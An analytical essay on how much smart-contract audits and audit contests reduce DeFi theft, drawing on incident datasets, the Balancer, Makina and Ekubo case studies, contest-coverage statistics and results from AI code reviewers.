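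In Beyer's figures for 2025, only 17 of 59 incidents hit audited protocols, but those 17 made up 71% of the losses. Excluding one theft, from Bybit, the audited share of the losses would have been about a quarter.

### The protocols that nobody attacked

As noted earlier, lists of victims alone can't show how much protection an audit gives. For that, we also need to know how common audits are among protocols in general:

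risk for audited protocols ÷ risk for unaudited ones = (audited victims ÷ unaudited victims) × (all unaudited protocols ÷ all audited protocols)

In Beyer's data the first bracket is 105 ÷ 113, or 0.93. Two studies give very different figures for the second. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, found audits for 73% of the protocols on their list, while Landsman and colleagues found them for 46%. The ratio is about 1.1 with the lower figure, which would mean that audits do nothing, and about 0.35 with the higher one, so an audit would appear to prevent roughly two attacks in three. This is only an illustration, since Beyer's victims include exchanges and the other two lists cover DeFi protocols, but it shows that the 48% means little by itself.

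Both of those studies include protocols that escaped attack, so they supply the comparison that the incident datasets lack. They reach different conclusions.

Zhou and colleagues checked which of 776 protocols on Ethereum and BNB Chain had been attacked by the end of April 2022. Attackers had hit 23 of the 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of the 213 unaudited ones (15.5%). The researchers infer that an audit can cut the risk by a factor of about four, though they call this a rough approximation because it rests on only 56 attacked protocols.

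Chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide, even with only 56 cases. The more serious problem is that the two groups may have differed in other ways. A team that pays for an audit may also be more competent and more careful with its keys, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. The researchers also took the audit records from June 2022, after the attacks. A protocol robbed in its first month had little time to buy an audit, while one that survived for two years had plenty, which makes audits look more protective than they are. Some victims buy an audit after being robbed, which has the opposite effect.

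The same paper also compares victims with each other and finds no strong evidence that those with an audit or an emergency pause suffered less harm. This is consistent with the fourfold difference, because an audit could prevent many attacks without limiting the damage from those that succeed.

Landsman and colleagues used a larger sample and tried harder to compare similar protocols. They followed 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, about 4% of which were hacked within six months. In the raw data, protocols audited before launch were more likely to be hacked. The researchers attribute this to selection, since riskier and more complex projects are more likely to buy an audit.

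To correct for that, they matched audited protocols with unaudited ones that had similar features, such as use of oracles, outside funding and deployment on several blockchains. After matching, the difference in hacking rates was not statistically significant. They also used an August 2022 FBI notice that urged investors to check for audits. The notice increased auditing among protocols governed by their token holders, and the researchers assume it did not affect who was hacked in any other way. They again found no significant effect of auditing on hacking, but this test is weak because the notice increased auditing only modestly.

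A study of this size could easily find no significant difference even if audits prevented enough attacks to be worth paying for. Suppose attackers hit 4% of unaudited protocols, half of them through contract code, and an audit prevents half of the attacks through code. The rate for audited protocols would then be 3%. With about 1,900 audited and 2,200 unaudited protocols, a difference of one percentage point would fall slightly short of the usual threshold for significance, and matching would leave fewer protocols to compare.

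Landsman and colleagues also report fewer breaches among protocols that hired one of the most popular audit firms or ran a bug bounty, but these results are less convincing. One of their tests showed no benefit from hiring a popular firm. Other tests rely on the assumption that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 affected the security of teams' code only by changing whom they hired. Yet the researchers also argue that teams used ChatGPT to check their own code more thoroughly, which would affect security directly. Their estimate for bounties, taken literally, is that they reduce the probability of a breach by 28 percentage points, but only about 4% of protocols were breached in their first six months.

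The team also seems to have become more cautious. A later abstract, which Lyandres posted under the title *Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols*, calls the evidence descriptive. It still reports no significant association between an audit at launch and breaches or losses, but no longer says that popular firms and bounties are associated with fewer breaches. Lyandres lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*.

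Studies have compared audited protocols with unaudited ones, but they haven't settled how much audits reduce risk. The estimate of a fourfold reduction is probably too high, since the study behind it did not adjust for differences between teams that buy audits and teams that don't, and the better-controlled study could not detect an effect. Neither study separates attacks on reviewed code from other attacks. If most attacks on audited protocols bypass the reviewed code, even an excellent audit would only modestly reduce the total number of attacks, and a study that counts every kind of hack would have trouble detecting the reduction.

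### How far scope explains the losses

The people who blame scope are mostly right about where the money was lost. In Beyer's data, exchanges and bridges, where they would expect the worst thefts, had 21% of the incidents but about 60% of the losses. Other counts from 2026 also show smaller thefts through code and larger thefts by other means. Hacken attributes 44 of the 67 incidents in the second quarter to contract bugs, but only about 11% of the losses. CertiK, another audit firm, traced 204 incidents and $152 million in losses in the first half of the year to code flaws. Its totals for the period were 344 incidents and $1.31 billion, according to The Defiant's *CertiK Says H1 2026 Web3 Losses Topped $1.31B*.

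They are less right about the number of incidents. In the ack3 data, 20 of the 68 attacks on projects with a known audit (about 29%) exploited flaws in code that an auditor had agreed to review, and reviewing keys, websites and cloud accounts would not have helped those victims. The proportion is lower in the sample that dev.ua describes, at about 11% of attacks on audited projects, so the true figure is uncertain.

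Which measure matters more depends on the project. A large bridge or exchange should worry first about who can sign its transactions, because that is how catastrophic losses happen. A small lending protocol with a few contracts and little else to attack has more reason to look at the number of incidents, a substantial minority of which exploited flaws in reviewed code.

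## Flaws that reviewers saw or could have seen and still passed

Counting thefts inside and outside audit scope means classifying each piece of code as either reviewed or not, but auditors may read only part of the code that causes a flaw, report a problem without knowing how serious it is, or warn about a danger in code they have agreed not to examine. Balancer is the best case to study because two of its audit firms explained, within days of the theft, what they had reviewed and when. Both firms were defending their reputations, so their dates are more useful than their conclusions.

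### How a rounding error became dangerous

On 3 November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from the second version of Balancer, across nine blockchains. The security company Cyvers put the loss at about $128 million that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total at over $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied Balancer's code and its flaw. About $45 million of that total was reportedly recovered.

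Most of the drained pools were for tokens that trade at nearly the same price or at a known exchange rate. To compare the tokens, the program first multiplies each amount by a scaling factor. Smart contracts calculate in whole units, so when a multiplication produces a fraction, the program has to drop it or round it up. Suppose the factor is 1.09 and the program always drops the fraction:

| Balance | Exact result | Rounded down | Share lost |
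|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,010 | 1,090,010.9 | 1,090,010 | 0.00008% |
| 1,010 | 1,100.9 | 1,100 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 10.9 | 10 | 8.3% |

The program loses nine-tenths of a unit each time. That is negligible with a balance of a million, but with a balance of ten it makes the result wrong by about a twelfth. An exchange should also round up what a trader pays in and round down what it pays out, so that any error favours the pool. Balancer's scaling function rounded everything down, so on one side of a trade the error favoured the trader.

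In a comment beside the function, the developers wrote that the two sides should round in different directions, but that they had rounded both the same way because they expected the impact "to be minimal". In an earlier version of the comment, they also wrote that there would be no rounding error unless someone replaced the calculation of the scaling factors.

In OpenZeppelin's account of the theft, Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) quote both versions and explain why the calculation mattered. The original factors only corrected for tokens that use different numbers of decimal places. They were whole powers of ten, so multiplying by them left no fraction to drop. In July 2021, Balancer's developers began to include exchange rates in the factors for some pools, which introduced a rounding error. The error was tiny at ordinary balances, and Certora (2025), another security firm, also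 calls it negligible in most situations. It became large only when a pool held very little, and attackers were able to create that condition.

### What Balancer's auditors reviewed

The dates below come from the accounts by Brener and colleagues and by Trail of Bits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin reviews the first pools, the central contract that handles trades, and the scaling function |
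| April 2021 | Trail of Bits reviews a version without the flaw, finds similar rounding problems and adds a guide to rounding to its report |
| 16 July 2021 | Developers add exchange rates to the scaling factors of one type of pool |
| 23 August–10 September 2021 | OpenZeppelin reviews changes to the original stable pool and its mathematics |
| 1 September 2021 | Developers make the same change in a second type, Linear Pools |
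| 20 September 2021 | Developers add the type of pool that attackers later drained, with the same change |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reviews Linear Pools and reports a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
| September 2022 | Trail of Bits reviews the type of pool later drained, without the mathematics library |

OpenZeppelin says it audited Balancer before the flaw existed, which is true only of the first audit. When the second began, the flawed change had been in one type of pool for more than five weeks, and the developers extended it to another type during the audit. The second audit did not cover the flaw because neither type was in scope.

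OpenZeppelin had also reviewed the scaling function in its first audit, when the function was safe only as long as nobody replaced the factors. The developers replaced them four months later. An auditor could reasonably have listed the function's dependence on the factors staying the same as a minor finding, but Brener and colleagues do not mention whether anyone did.

Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. Its auditors had found several rounding problems in April, so in October they flagged the way Linear Pools used the math library. They couldn't determine how serious the problem was, so they recommended thorough fuzzing of the rounding direction in every calculation. The firm says this was the flaw that attackers later used, but doesn't say what Balancer did about the recommendation.

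The 2022 review is harder to defend. Less than a year after reporting a problem with how one pool used the library, Trail of Bits reviewed another pool that depended on the library but left the library out of the review. The firm disclosed the exclusion in its audit report, and a client may have good reasons not to pay again for a review of older code. But the exclusion may not fully explain why the firm missed the flaw. Brener and colleagues trace the flaw to the shared scaling function and to the exchange rates that the drained pools fed into it. On their account, part of the flaw was in the pool contracts, which Trail of Bits did review.

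By the end of 2022, some version of every part involved had been in an auditor's scope. OpenZeppelin had reviewed the scaling function, the central contract and the stable pool mathematics, and Trail of Bits had reviewed the pools that combined them. Four firms reviewed Balancer's second version, each with a different scope, and the danger came from how the parts worked together.

OpenZeppelin's remedy is a long-term security partner who follows the whole codebase as it changes. Trail of Bits' record with Balancer suggests that a long relationship isn't enough. The firm reviewed Balancer three times in 2021 and once in 2022. By the last review, it had on file both a guide to Balancer's rounding and an unresolved finding about it, but this knowledge was of limited use in a review that excluded the relevant library.

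### Makina and the scripts outside the scope

Makina Finance manages deposits across several blockchains. Depositors own shares whose price depends on the total value of Makina's holdings. To value each holding, the core contracts run a small script that a risk manager has approved. On 20 January 2026, attackers took about $4.13 million. CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* attributes the loss to a share price that depended on current figures from exchange pools, which a very large trade can briefly distort.

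ChainSecurity, an audit firm, had been reviewing the core contracts since May 2025. It received its last pre-theft version on 9 January, and the theft followed eleven days later. ChainSecurity's *Code Assessment of the Makina Core Smart Contracts* (2026) lists two high-severity and five medium-severity findings, all of which Makina fixed. Several concerned ways the value of the holdings or the share price could be miscalculated, so the auditors were looking for errors in the right calculation.

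The agreed scope excluded the valuation scripts and all other configuration. In its notes, ChainSecurity still warned risk managers that the scripts must price holdings robustly and that assets such as shares in a liquidity pool need careful thought about manipulation. It also pointed out that anyone could trigger a valuation. The published edition is dated six days after the theft, so the wording may have changed, but ChainSecurity labels these notes as applying to the first version, from May 2025.

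Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026), which is scathing about the whole arrangement, counts six audits and quotes a scope document from Cantina, a security review company, that excluded some losses caused by manipulated prices or liquidity pools. If the quotation is accurate, two sets of reviewers had identified the danger in writing, but neither had agreed to check for it.

Gattermayer and colleagues count the Makina theft as inside the audit's scope because they matched the affected code to the version of 9 January. This is defensible for the core contracts, which accepted whatever value an approved script produced and let anyone start the calculation. After the theft, Makina added a limit on how fast the share price can change and a setting that lets only authorised accounts trigger a valuation. Both changed code that ChainSecurity had reviewed, and an auditor could have proposed them earlier. But the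 script that produced the wrong value was outside ChainSecurity's scope, so the classification covers only part of what went wrong.

### Ekubo and the routers

Ekubo is an exchange protocol. Code4rena's *Ekubo* (2025) describes a contest that ran from 19 November to 10 December 2025, offered $183,500 in prizes and covered 6,283 lines of code. The contest report (Code4rena, 2025) contains four medium-severity findings. On 5 May 2026, attackers stole about $1.42 million from people who had allowed certain Ekubo routers to spend their tokens. A router is a contract that passes a user's trade to the exchange, and these routers did not check that the tokens they spent belonged to the person requesting the trade.

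Gattermayer and colleagues also count this theft as in scope, again with a match to the exact version reviewed. Most of the other evidence suggests it was out of scope. According to Revoke.cash's *Ekubo Hack* (2026), the attackers used routers that Ekubo had built to make trades cheaper and had chosen not to have audited because it considered them low risk. The contest covered two other routers, which may explain the confusion. An alert from the security company Blockaid, quoted by ForkLog, calls the exploited contract "v2", while Ekubo's published list of audits describes the contest as a review of V3.

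That list doesn't settle whether an outside auditor had read the exploited routers, because another firm, Plainshift, reviewed the "periphery" of V2 in early 2025, and that term can include routers. Most likely none had, since Revoke.cash's account, though second-hand, is specific about what Ekubo decided and why.

Ekubo may have thought the routers low risk because a router doesn't hold deposits, but the users' permission to spend was worth almost as much to a thief as deposits. The decision also seems inconsistent with the contest instructions, in which Ekubo asked entrants to treat every block of hand-optimised low-level code as suspect. A router designed to save on fees is likely to contain such code.

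Moving Ekubo outside scope reduces the inside-scope share only slightly, from 20 of 68 incidents (29%) to 19 (28%), and moving Makina as well reduces it to 18 (26%). The two cases matter more for the claim that attackers exploit code that auditors have just read. A matching hash identifies only the snapshot that the auditors received, and the flawed part may not have been among the files they agreed to read, or even in the snapshot. Without Ekubo and Makina, the only recent inside-scope case is Aftermath Finance, which lost about $1.14 million in April 2026 through what BlockSec classes as a business logic flaw.

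### Five ways for a flaw to survive review

| Kind of failure | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the code | Ekubo's cheaper routers, probably | A wider scope |
| Reviewers read it and did not notice | The 11 projects in which Feng and colleagues found that auditors had looked for the right type of flaw | Another reviewer or a better tool |
| Someone noticed and underrated it | The developers' comment about Balancer's rounding | Working out the worst case |
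| Auditors reported it and the flaw remained | Trail of Bits' finding of October 2021 | Keeping the finding open until someone resolved it |
| Few people thought that kind of flaw dangerous | Rounding errors in 2021 | Rereading old code after each new kind of theft |

Balancer fits at least three of these kinds of failure, and the 2022 review may also make it a case where reviewers read the flawed code without noticing the problem. Makina is somewhere between unread code and an unheeded warning. A dataset that gives each theft one cause, or only marks it as inside or outside scope, omits most of this detail and doesn't show that each kind of failure needs a different remedy. For example, a second reviewer with the same scope would not have helped Ekubo, and Trail of Bits would not have learned how much the rounding error was worth from a wider scope alone.

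None of the three cases is a clean example of what people usually mean by a failed audit, in which competent reviewers read the code and did not notice the flaw. This may be because such cases are less likely to be documented. A firm that had reported a related problem, or had excluded the relevant files, can publish that in its defence, but a firm that simply overlooked a flaw has little reason to write about it. Plain oversight may still be common, as the study by Feng and colleagues suggested.

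Trail of Bits declined to rate the severity of the rounding problem. That was honest, but a finding without a rating leaves the client to guess how urgently to act. Contest rules discourage such findings. Ekubo's contest, like most, required a working test of any serious flaw. It also paid nothing for a submission that the judge downgraded to low. Reports of low-risk problems had their own pool of $3,200, less than 2% of the total. An entrant who suspected something like Balancer's rounding error, but could not show how it would cause a loss, would have had little reason to spend time on it. These rules make sense when a hundred people are submitting guesses, but they also screen out the kind of early warning that Balancer received in 2021.

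### Were any of these unknown unknowns?

Reviewers already knew to look for these kinds of flaws, so none was an unknown unknown. Trail of Bits had written a guide to rounding for Balancer before the flaw entered the code. ChainSecurity's notes for Makina described pool price manipulation in general terms, and Rekt calls the attack "textbook". Ekubo's routers spent money without properly checking whose it was, which is one of the first flaws an auditor would look for.

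Balancer is the best candidate for an exception because its flaw came from a combination of parts. People knew that the function rounded in the wrong direction for some amounts and that small balances magnify rounding errors. OpenZeppelin had also reviewed the contract that processes several trades together. Apparently nobody had seen that these could be combined to take more than $100 million. A reviewer could have known every relevant kind of flaw and still missed this one, so a longer checklist would not necessarily have helped.

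Unknown unknowns have existed in this field, but a large theft tends to make them widely known. Trail of Bits recalls that attacks through manipulated prices still counted as a novel threat in 2022. In 2023, attackers used a rounding flaw to drain the lending protocol Hundred Finance completely. The same flaw then turned up in other protocols, and it was already public knowledge when one of them, Sonne Finance, suffered one of the largest thefts of 2024.

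Contracts that passed review before a kind of flaw was known can keep running after it is discovered. Balancer's pools did so from 2023 until the theft. These cases can't show how many kinds of flaw remain unknown, because they include only flaws that someone has found.

### The danger in 2021 and the problem of hindsight

Trail of Bits argues that the risk was hard to judge at the time. The biggest thefts of 2021 exploited access control flaws, stolen keys and compromised websites, and the industry did not expect attackers to exploit arithmetic. The firm says its staff already thought rounding got too little attention, and that they reported a similar issue that year in Uniswap, another exchange protocol. It has since tightened its grading. In 2021 it rated the arithmetic of Balancer's Linear Pools "Moderate", and today it would rate any codebase without a thorough rounding strategy "Weak".

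This is a good defence for October 2021, when the auditors noticed the problem, admitted that they could not tell how serious it was, and recommended a sensible way to find out more. It is weaker for September 2022, when the firm already had its own finding. It does not cover the period after Hundred Finance, when rounding errors had already emptied a protocol and the Balancer finding was still on file. No auditor was under contract to revisit the finding, and Balancer was best placed to do so because it had the report and was responsible for the pools.

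Critics have to allow for hindsight, which makes almost any flaw look findable. Once we know which calculation mattered, the comment beside it looks like an admission of the flaw, but codebases contain many comments about small approximations that never caused harm. The Trail of Bits report on Sherlock described earlier, also from 2021, also had a finding of undetermined severity, about compiler optimizations. A reader at the time had no obvious way to tell which of the two findings would matter.

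The best evidence that the flaw was hard to exploit is that more than three years passed between Trail of Bits' review of the pools and the theft, although the code was public and the reward was enormous. It seems harsh to expect a team on a fixed schedule to have worked out what took attackers so long. Brener and colleagues add that OpenZeppelin alone has reported more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before the code went into use, and such successes never appear in case studies of thefts.

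The comment, the rounding guide and the October finding were all written before the theft, however, so they show what people knew without the benefit of hindsight. Developers and auditors had recognised the hazard, though the documents don't show that anyone could have known its size. It is therefore unfair to say that the reviewers should have foreseen the attack, but a written question about the safety of other people's money did go unanswered for four years.

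If Revoke.cash's account is correct, Ekubo's decision not to audit its routers can be criticised without hindsight, because the routers had permission to spend users' tokens from the start. Makina's case is less clear. ChainSecurity told risk managers what the scripts had to withstand, but its core review would not have revealed whether the scripts did.

None of this can show how likely a competent reviewer was to notice a given flaw. Measuring that would require many reviewers to read the same code without knowing its flaws in advance, and a record of who found what. Audit contests come close to meeting these conditions.

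## How much each extra reviewer adds in audit contests

A contest report credits everyone who reported each serious flaw, so one can leave out some of the entrants and see which flaws would have gone unreported. Joran Honig did this with Code4rena's reports in a 2024 analysis for Consensys Diligence, and published the code, which shows what each figure measures.

### The smallest group that would have found everything

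For each contest, Honig used a solver to find the coverage set, the smallest group of entrants whose reports together include every confirmed flaw. Suppose the judges confirm five flaws. One entrant reported the first three, another reported the last two, and thirty others each reported one or two of the first three. The coverage set is the first two entrants, because their reports together include all five flaws.

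The average number of entrants almost doubled over the period, but the smallest group, which includes everyone who was alone in reporting a flaw, stayed about the same size. Most of the additional entrants therefore probably reported only flaws that someone else also reported.

The size of the smallest group of reviewers who together account for every flaw found in a contest doesn't show how many flaws the whole crowd found. For example, 20 people might find ten flaws in one contest, and 40 people might find 14 in another. If four people account for all the flaws in each contest, the smallest group is the same size, even though the larger crowd found four more flaws. A larger crowd is also more likely to include very good reviewers, who each find more of the flaws and so can keep the group small.

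The growth in entrants is less certain than the steady size of the group. Honig tested whether each series kept returning to a stable level and found that the group's size did (p = 0.03). The test did not show a stable level for the number of entrants (p = 0.22), but this is only weak evidence of growth. The published growth rate of about 1.2 entrants a month is an average of monthly changes, so it depends only on the first and last months.

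The smallest group can be identified only after the contest, and past groups would be a poor guide to future ones. A reviewer can get into the group by being the only one to notice a single flaw, which may be partly luck.

### What the best reviewers add

To see how quickly findings accumulate, Honig rated the entrants with TrueSkill, a system for ranking players of online games, treating each contest as a match. A High finding was worth 9 points, a Medium 3 and anything less serious 1. Honig then added a contest's entrants one at a time, starting with the highest rated, and tracked the share of the contest's points that their combined findings covered.

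The first few reviewers contributed the most new flaws, and later reviewers contributed fewer and fewer. The total rose more slowly when Honig started with the lowest-rated reviewers. Removing the highest-rated reviewers reduced the total most, but the rest still found a fair share of the flaws. In larger contests, the gains from extra reviewers took longer to shrink. Honig doesn't explain this, but larger contests may have had more code and more flaws to find.

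Like recall, these curves count only reported flaws. They reach 100% when the last person joins, so they would flatten even if many flaws remained in the code. The data also leave out entrants without a credited finding, and Code4rena often did not record who reported minor flaws. The average person who signed up for a contest therefore added less than the curves suggest.

Honig took the ten highest-rated auditors and calculated, for each contest in which one of them had reported something, what share of the severity-weighted findings came from that person alone. The average was 8.9%, with a 95% interval from 7.1% to 10.8%. In a contest with four High and twelve Medium findings, that would equal about two of the Mediums.

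Contributions varied widely around that average. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across about 176 appearances by the ten auditors. Since a contribution can't be negative, the auditors must have added little or nothing unique in many contests and a great deal in some others.

The 8.9% figure probably overstates somewhat what a top auditor would add. It leaves out contests that a top auditor entered without finding anything. Honig also ranked people using the same contests that produced the figure, so a few lucky unique findings could put someone in the top ten. However, Honig notes that the rating system had little tuning and that a better one might identify stronger auditors, which would raise the figure.

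Even with these biases, the result shows that a finished contest report can mislead. If one of these auditors had skipped the contest, the report would have lacked the flaws that only that auditor found but looked just as complete. Reports from contests that such auditors did skip probably have similar gaps.

### A contest with 896 submitters

Xue and colleagues entered their AI reviewer in a live contest that ended in November 2026. In that contest, 896 people submitted reports for a share of $50,000, compared with an average of a little over 100 participants per contest on Code4rena. The judges confirmed 8 High, 64 Medium, 151 low-severity and 229 informational flaws. The paper doesn't name the project or the platform, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check.

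The best of the 896 entrants, including the AI entry, reported six of the eight High flaws. A client who had hired only one entrant, even the best, would have missed at least two. Only 13 people reported the flaw that let a pool rebalance itself repeatedly within one transaction with no limit on the combined effect. A reviewer had to follow the pool's records through two modules to notice it.

The AI entry found 34 of the 72 serious flaws (47%), the second-highest count, and finished third overall. The judges accepted 78 of its 84 reports. Its makers had added steps to check each finding against the contest rules, remove duplicates and confirm the flaw with a working test, so the result reflects the whole system, not just the scanner. Some of the other 895 entrants probably used AI as well, so the ranking doesn't compare AI with unaided people.

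The third-placed entry missed more than half of the serious flaws, and other entrants found the remaining 38. This is good evidence that the code needed more than one reviewer, but not that it needed 896. The paper doesn't report how few reviewers could have found all of these flaws.

Third place paid $1,136, about 2% of the pool, which is very little for an expert who has spent a week or more on the code. A scan by the AI reviewer cost about $5 in model charges on the paper's benchmark projects, not counting the extra checks. If prizes stay at this level, additional entrants are more likely to be people running AI tools than experts.

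### Developers and planted flaws

People who enter contests usually have some reason to think they are good at finding flaws. Andreina, Giesen and colleagues tested ordinary developers in *Defying the Odds* (2024). They recruited 35 people who had written contracts for the Solana blockchain, more than half of them through freelancing sites, and asked them to review three files of 60 to 140 lines. The researchers had planted four flaws: a missing check that an account's owner had signed, two arithmetic overflows, and a call to another program without checking which program it was.

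None of the 35 reviewers found all four flaws, and 28 found none. Twenty-nine would have released at least one of the flawed files. The number of flaws they found had no clear relationship with how long they had been reviewing Solana contracts or how many they had reviewed. But since only seven reviewers found any flaws, the study would probably have missed a modest benefit from experience.

The researchers avoided mentioning security to see what participants would notice in an ordinary code review. The participants had a median age of 23 and received $50 each. The results therefore show little about what paid auditors would miss, but they are a reasonable warning against relying on a colleague's routine approval.

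The developers did much better as a group than any one of them did alone. Together, they found all three kinds of flaw. Four people found the missing signature check, four found one of the overflows, and two found the unchecked call.

### Contests that turned up little

A contest with many reviewers doesn't always find many serious flaws. In 2025, Sherlock hosted a four-week contest for Fusaka, an upgrade to Ethereum. It covered 11 client programs, the software that runs the blockchain, rather than smart contracts. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025), valid findings earned double points in the first week and 1.5 times the usual points in the second.

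*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) reports that entrants made 366 submissions, of which the judges accepted 101. Five were high severity, two medium and eight low, which leaves 86 informational ones. Sherlock instead counts 99 findings, with four high, two medium, eight low and 85 informational. The number of high- or medium-severity findings was therefore seven by the paper's count and six by Sherlock's. The full $2 million prize pool was available only if someone found a critical flaw. Nobody did, so the pool was $500,000.

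Ethereum's developers had already reviewed the code extensively, so the contest reviewers could find only the flaws they had missed. Even four or five high-severity flaws may be a valuable result for software that secures hundreds of billions of dollars.

The Fusaka contest also shows why a count of valid findings can mislead. Kamba and Sannai entered with an AI system whose reports people checked before submission. They submitted 54 reports, 15% of the contest's total. The judges accepted 17, which made up 17% of all valid findings. One of these was low severity and the other 16 were informational, so the entry found none of the serious flaws. Of the 37 rejected reports, 21 assumed that an attacker could control something the contest rules treated as trusted.

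Sherlock's *A Model Codebase* (2026) describes a contest for Flying Tulip, a DeFi project, that drew even more reports but no serious findings. Hundreds of researchers submitted more than 2,000 reports for a share of $100,000, and none was a valid High or Medium. Several audit firms had already reviewed the code, and Sherlock sees the result as evidence that this careful preparation worked. It also says, correctly, that risk remains and that the result applies only to the contest's scope and judging rules.

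### How many people actually took part

Platforms often advertise how many people took part in a contest, but some count everyone who clicks a button to join. Tong cites a contest that advertised 573 participants, of whom only 58 had submitted a valid finding. In another, with 601 participants, about 50 scored more than one point. Tong's company owned Code4rena at the time and had a reason to pick examples that embarrassed its competitors, but the figures came from the competitors' own leaderboards.

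Sherlock says Fusaka drew over 510 participants, while Kamba and Sannai count 366 submissions. If both numbers are right, more than 140 participants submitted nothing. Sherlock also ran a contest for Bedrock, an upgrade to the Optimism blockchain. Maurelian, in *[FINAL] Upgrade #1*, reports 333 sign-ups and 314 submissions, including duplicates. Active entrants often submit several reports, so in both contests probably far fewer people did serious work than these figures suggest.

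| Contest | People counted | Reports submitted | Confirmed serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism Bedrock | 333 sign-ups | 314 | not given |
| Fusaka | over 510 participants | 366 | 6 or 7 |
| Flying Tulip | "hundreds" | over 2,000 | 0 |
| November 2026 | 896 submitters | not given | 72 |

The count of 896 includes only those who submitted a report, which is stricter than counting sign-ups, but submitting a report has also become easier. *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (Gülen, 2026) describes a 900% increase in reports to the bug bounty of Cosmos Labs, a blockchain developer, which was receiving 20 to 50 a day. Those were bounty reports, but Tong says all contest platforms also have a problem with AI spam. So although the contest's crowd was nine times as large as Code4rena's average, the code may have received much less than nine times the attention.

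The number of serious findings in these contests depends at least as much on the code's condition as on the number of reviewers, so comparing contests with different numbers of reviewers is a poor way to estimate what an extra reviewer adds. Honig's method is better because it compares different groups of reviewers on the same code.

### What the prizes encourage

Critics of contests mainly worry about where entrants spend their time. Paul Len of Runtime Verification makes the fullest case in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (2024). Len argues that the high pay for rare, severe flaws leads experienced entrants to look for the kinds they specialise in and then move to another contest. Code that seems unlikely to contain such a flaw may get only a quick look, or none.

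Experts also have to choose between contests. When Len was writing, five platforms had ten contests open between them. The four most recent averaged 5,342 lines of code and lasted two or three weeks. No leading auditor could have studied all ten properly, and Len worried that some would attract only junior reviewers. Honig's 8.9% is a rough estimate of what a contest loses when one top auditor goes elsewhere. Competition between contests may have eased since Code4rena closed, although Immunefi (2026) was still offering up to $250,000 in a contest for the Base blockchain that spring.

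Unlike a dedicated audit team, contest entrants don't agree to read everything in the scope. Honig says a major downside of contests is that there is no guarantee skilled people will look at the code. According to Tong, exclusive contracts with well-known researchers don't solve the problem, because they usually stop the researchers from working for rival platforms but don't require them to enter any particular contest.

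Refundable prize pools can make this worse. Under Zellic's standard terms for Code4rena, the client got back 96% of the pool if nobody found a High or Medium flaw. Tong admits that such terms make a contest less attractive to researchers and can reduce the number of flaws they report, but says that clients had come to expect refunds. The terms especially discourage researchers when the code has already been through several audits, because an entrant may spend weeks on it and earn almost nothing. A contest that finds no serious flaws may therefore have had fewer careful reviewers than one would expect from its prize pool.

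Extra reviewers also take up the project's time. A lead developer told Len that answering entrants' questions had filled most of the working day for two weeks. In the Fusaka contest, nearly three-quarters of the submissions were invalid, and someone had to assess each one.

The platforms have replied to some of these criticisms. In Blockworks' *Ethereum puts Fusaka code under Sherlock’s magnifying glass*, a Sherlock representative said that the Fusaka contest rewarded work on every feature equally because payment depended on a flaw's severity, not its location. This addresses only part of Len's objection, because even with equal rates, entrants have good reason to concentrate on the parts where they expect to find severe flaws.

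Zellic takes almost the opposite view from Len, since it expects a crowd to cover the less critical code that its own auditors have little time for. The November 2026 contest gives this some support, because its entrants reported 380 confirmed low-severity and informational flaws. Even the entrant with the third-highest count of low-severity flaws found only 24 of the 151, so many people must have contributed a few each. But a list of findings doesn't show who read which files. A file with no reported flaws may be sound, or everyone may have skipped it.

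Platforms have also tried to ensure that at least some skilled people take part. Honig mentions that Sherlock paid some auditors a fixed wage, and Sherlock's documentation lists reviews by an appointed team alongside contests. Len, whose employer sells audits, recommends using both formats, with an audit firm preparing the code before the contest and checking the repairs afterwards. Len would spend no more than half of the initial security budget on prizes. Combining the formats addresses the main weakness of contests, which is that nobody is responsible for reading all of the code.

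### How quickly findings rise with numbers

More reviewers generally find more flaws, but how many more depends on how many of them can see each flaw. When some reviewers found a flaw and others missed it, we can calculate the chance that a smaller group, picked at random from the same reviewers, would have included at least one who found it. This calculation works whether or not the reviewers made their mistakes independently.

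| Reviewers picked at random | Missing signature check (4 of 35 developers) | Unchecked call (2 of 35 developers) | High flaw of November 2026 (13 of 896 entrants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 6% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 48% | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 76% | 50% | 14% |
| 20 | 97% | 82% | 26% |
| 50 | – | – | 53% |
| 100 | – | – | 79% |
| 200 | – | – | 96% |

For the High flaw, the first 50 reviewers raise the chance of detection by 53 percentage points, the next 50 add 26 points, and the 100 after that add 17. Xue and colleagues chose this flaw as an example of one that is hard to find, so smaller groups would probably have been enough for most of the others. If only one of the 896 reviewers could see a flaw, a random half of them would have a 50% chance of including that person.

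A client who can choose reviewers will probably gain more from one more proven expert than from dozens of unknown entrants. Unique findings tend to come from a few people. Sherlock calls them "quite rare" in contests with more than 400 researchers, yet one person had 30 of them in 2025. Experts of that level still add about 9% to a typical contest's severity-weighted findings after a whole crowd has read the same code, so it would be unwise to assume that the last expert to look found everything.

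## What AI reviewers find and miss in smart contracts

A language model can now serve as an extra reviewer. Earlier automated tools followed rules that people had written, so they found only the flaws that someone had described in general terms.

In *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues studied 516 flaws: 462 that Code4rena had graded High in contests between April 2021 and June 2022, and 54 from attacks and bug bounties on live contracts in the first half of 2022. More than 80% of the exploitable ones were beyond existing tools. In most software, a security flaw takes one of a few forms, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and a tool can search for that form. In a smart contract, almost any wrong result can cost someone money, so a tool would need a definition of the right result. About 40% of the flaws that tools could not find were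 so specific to one project that no general rule would have caught them. The researchers thought tools could eventually detect the rest. The 80% figure may slightly understate what the tools can find, since a team can run them before a contest and fix whatever they flag.

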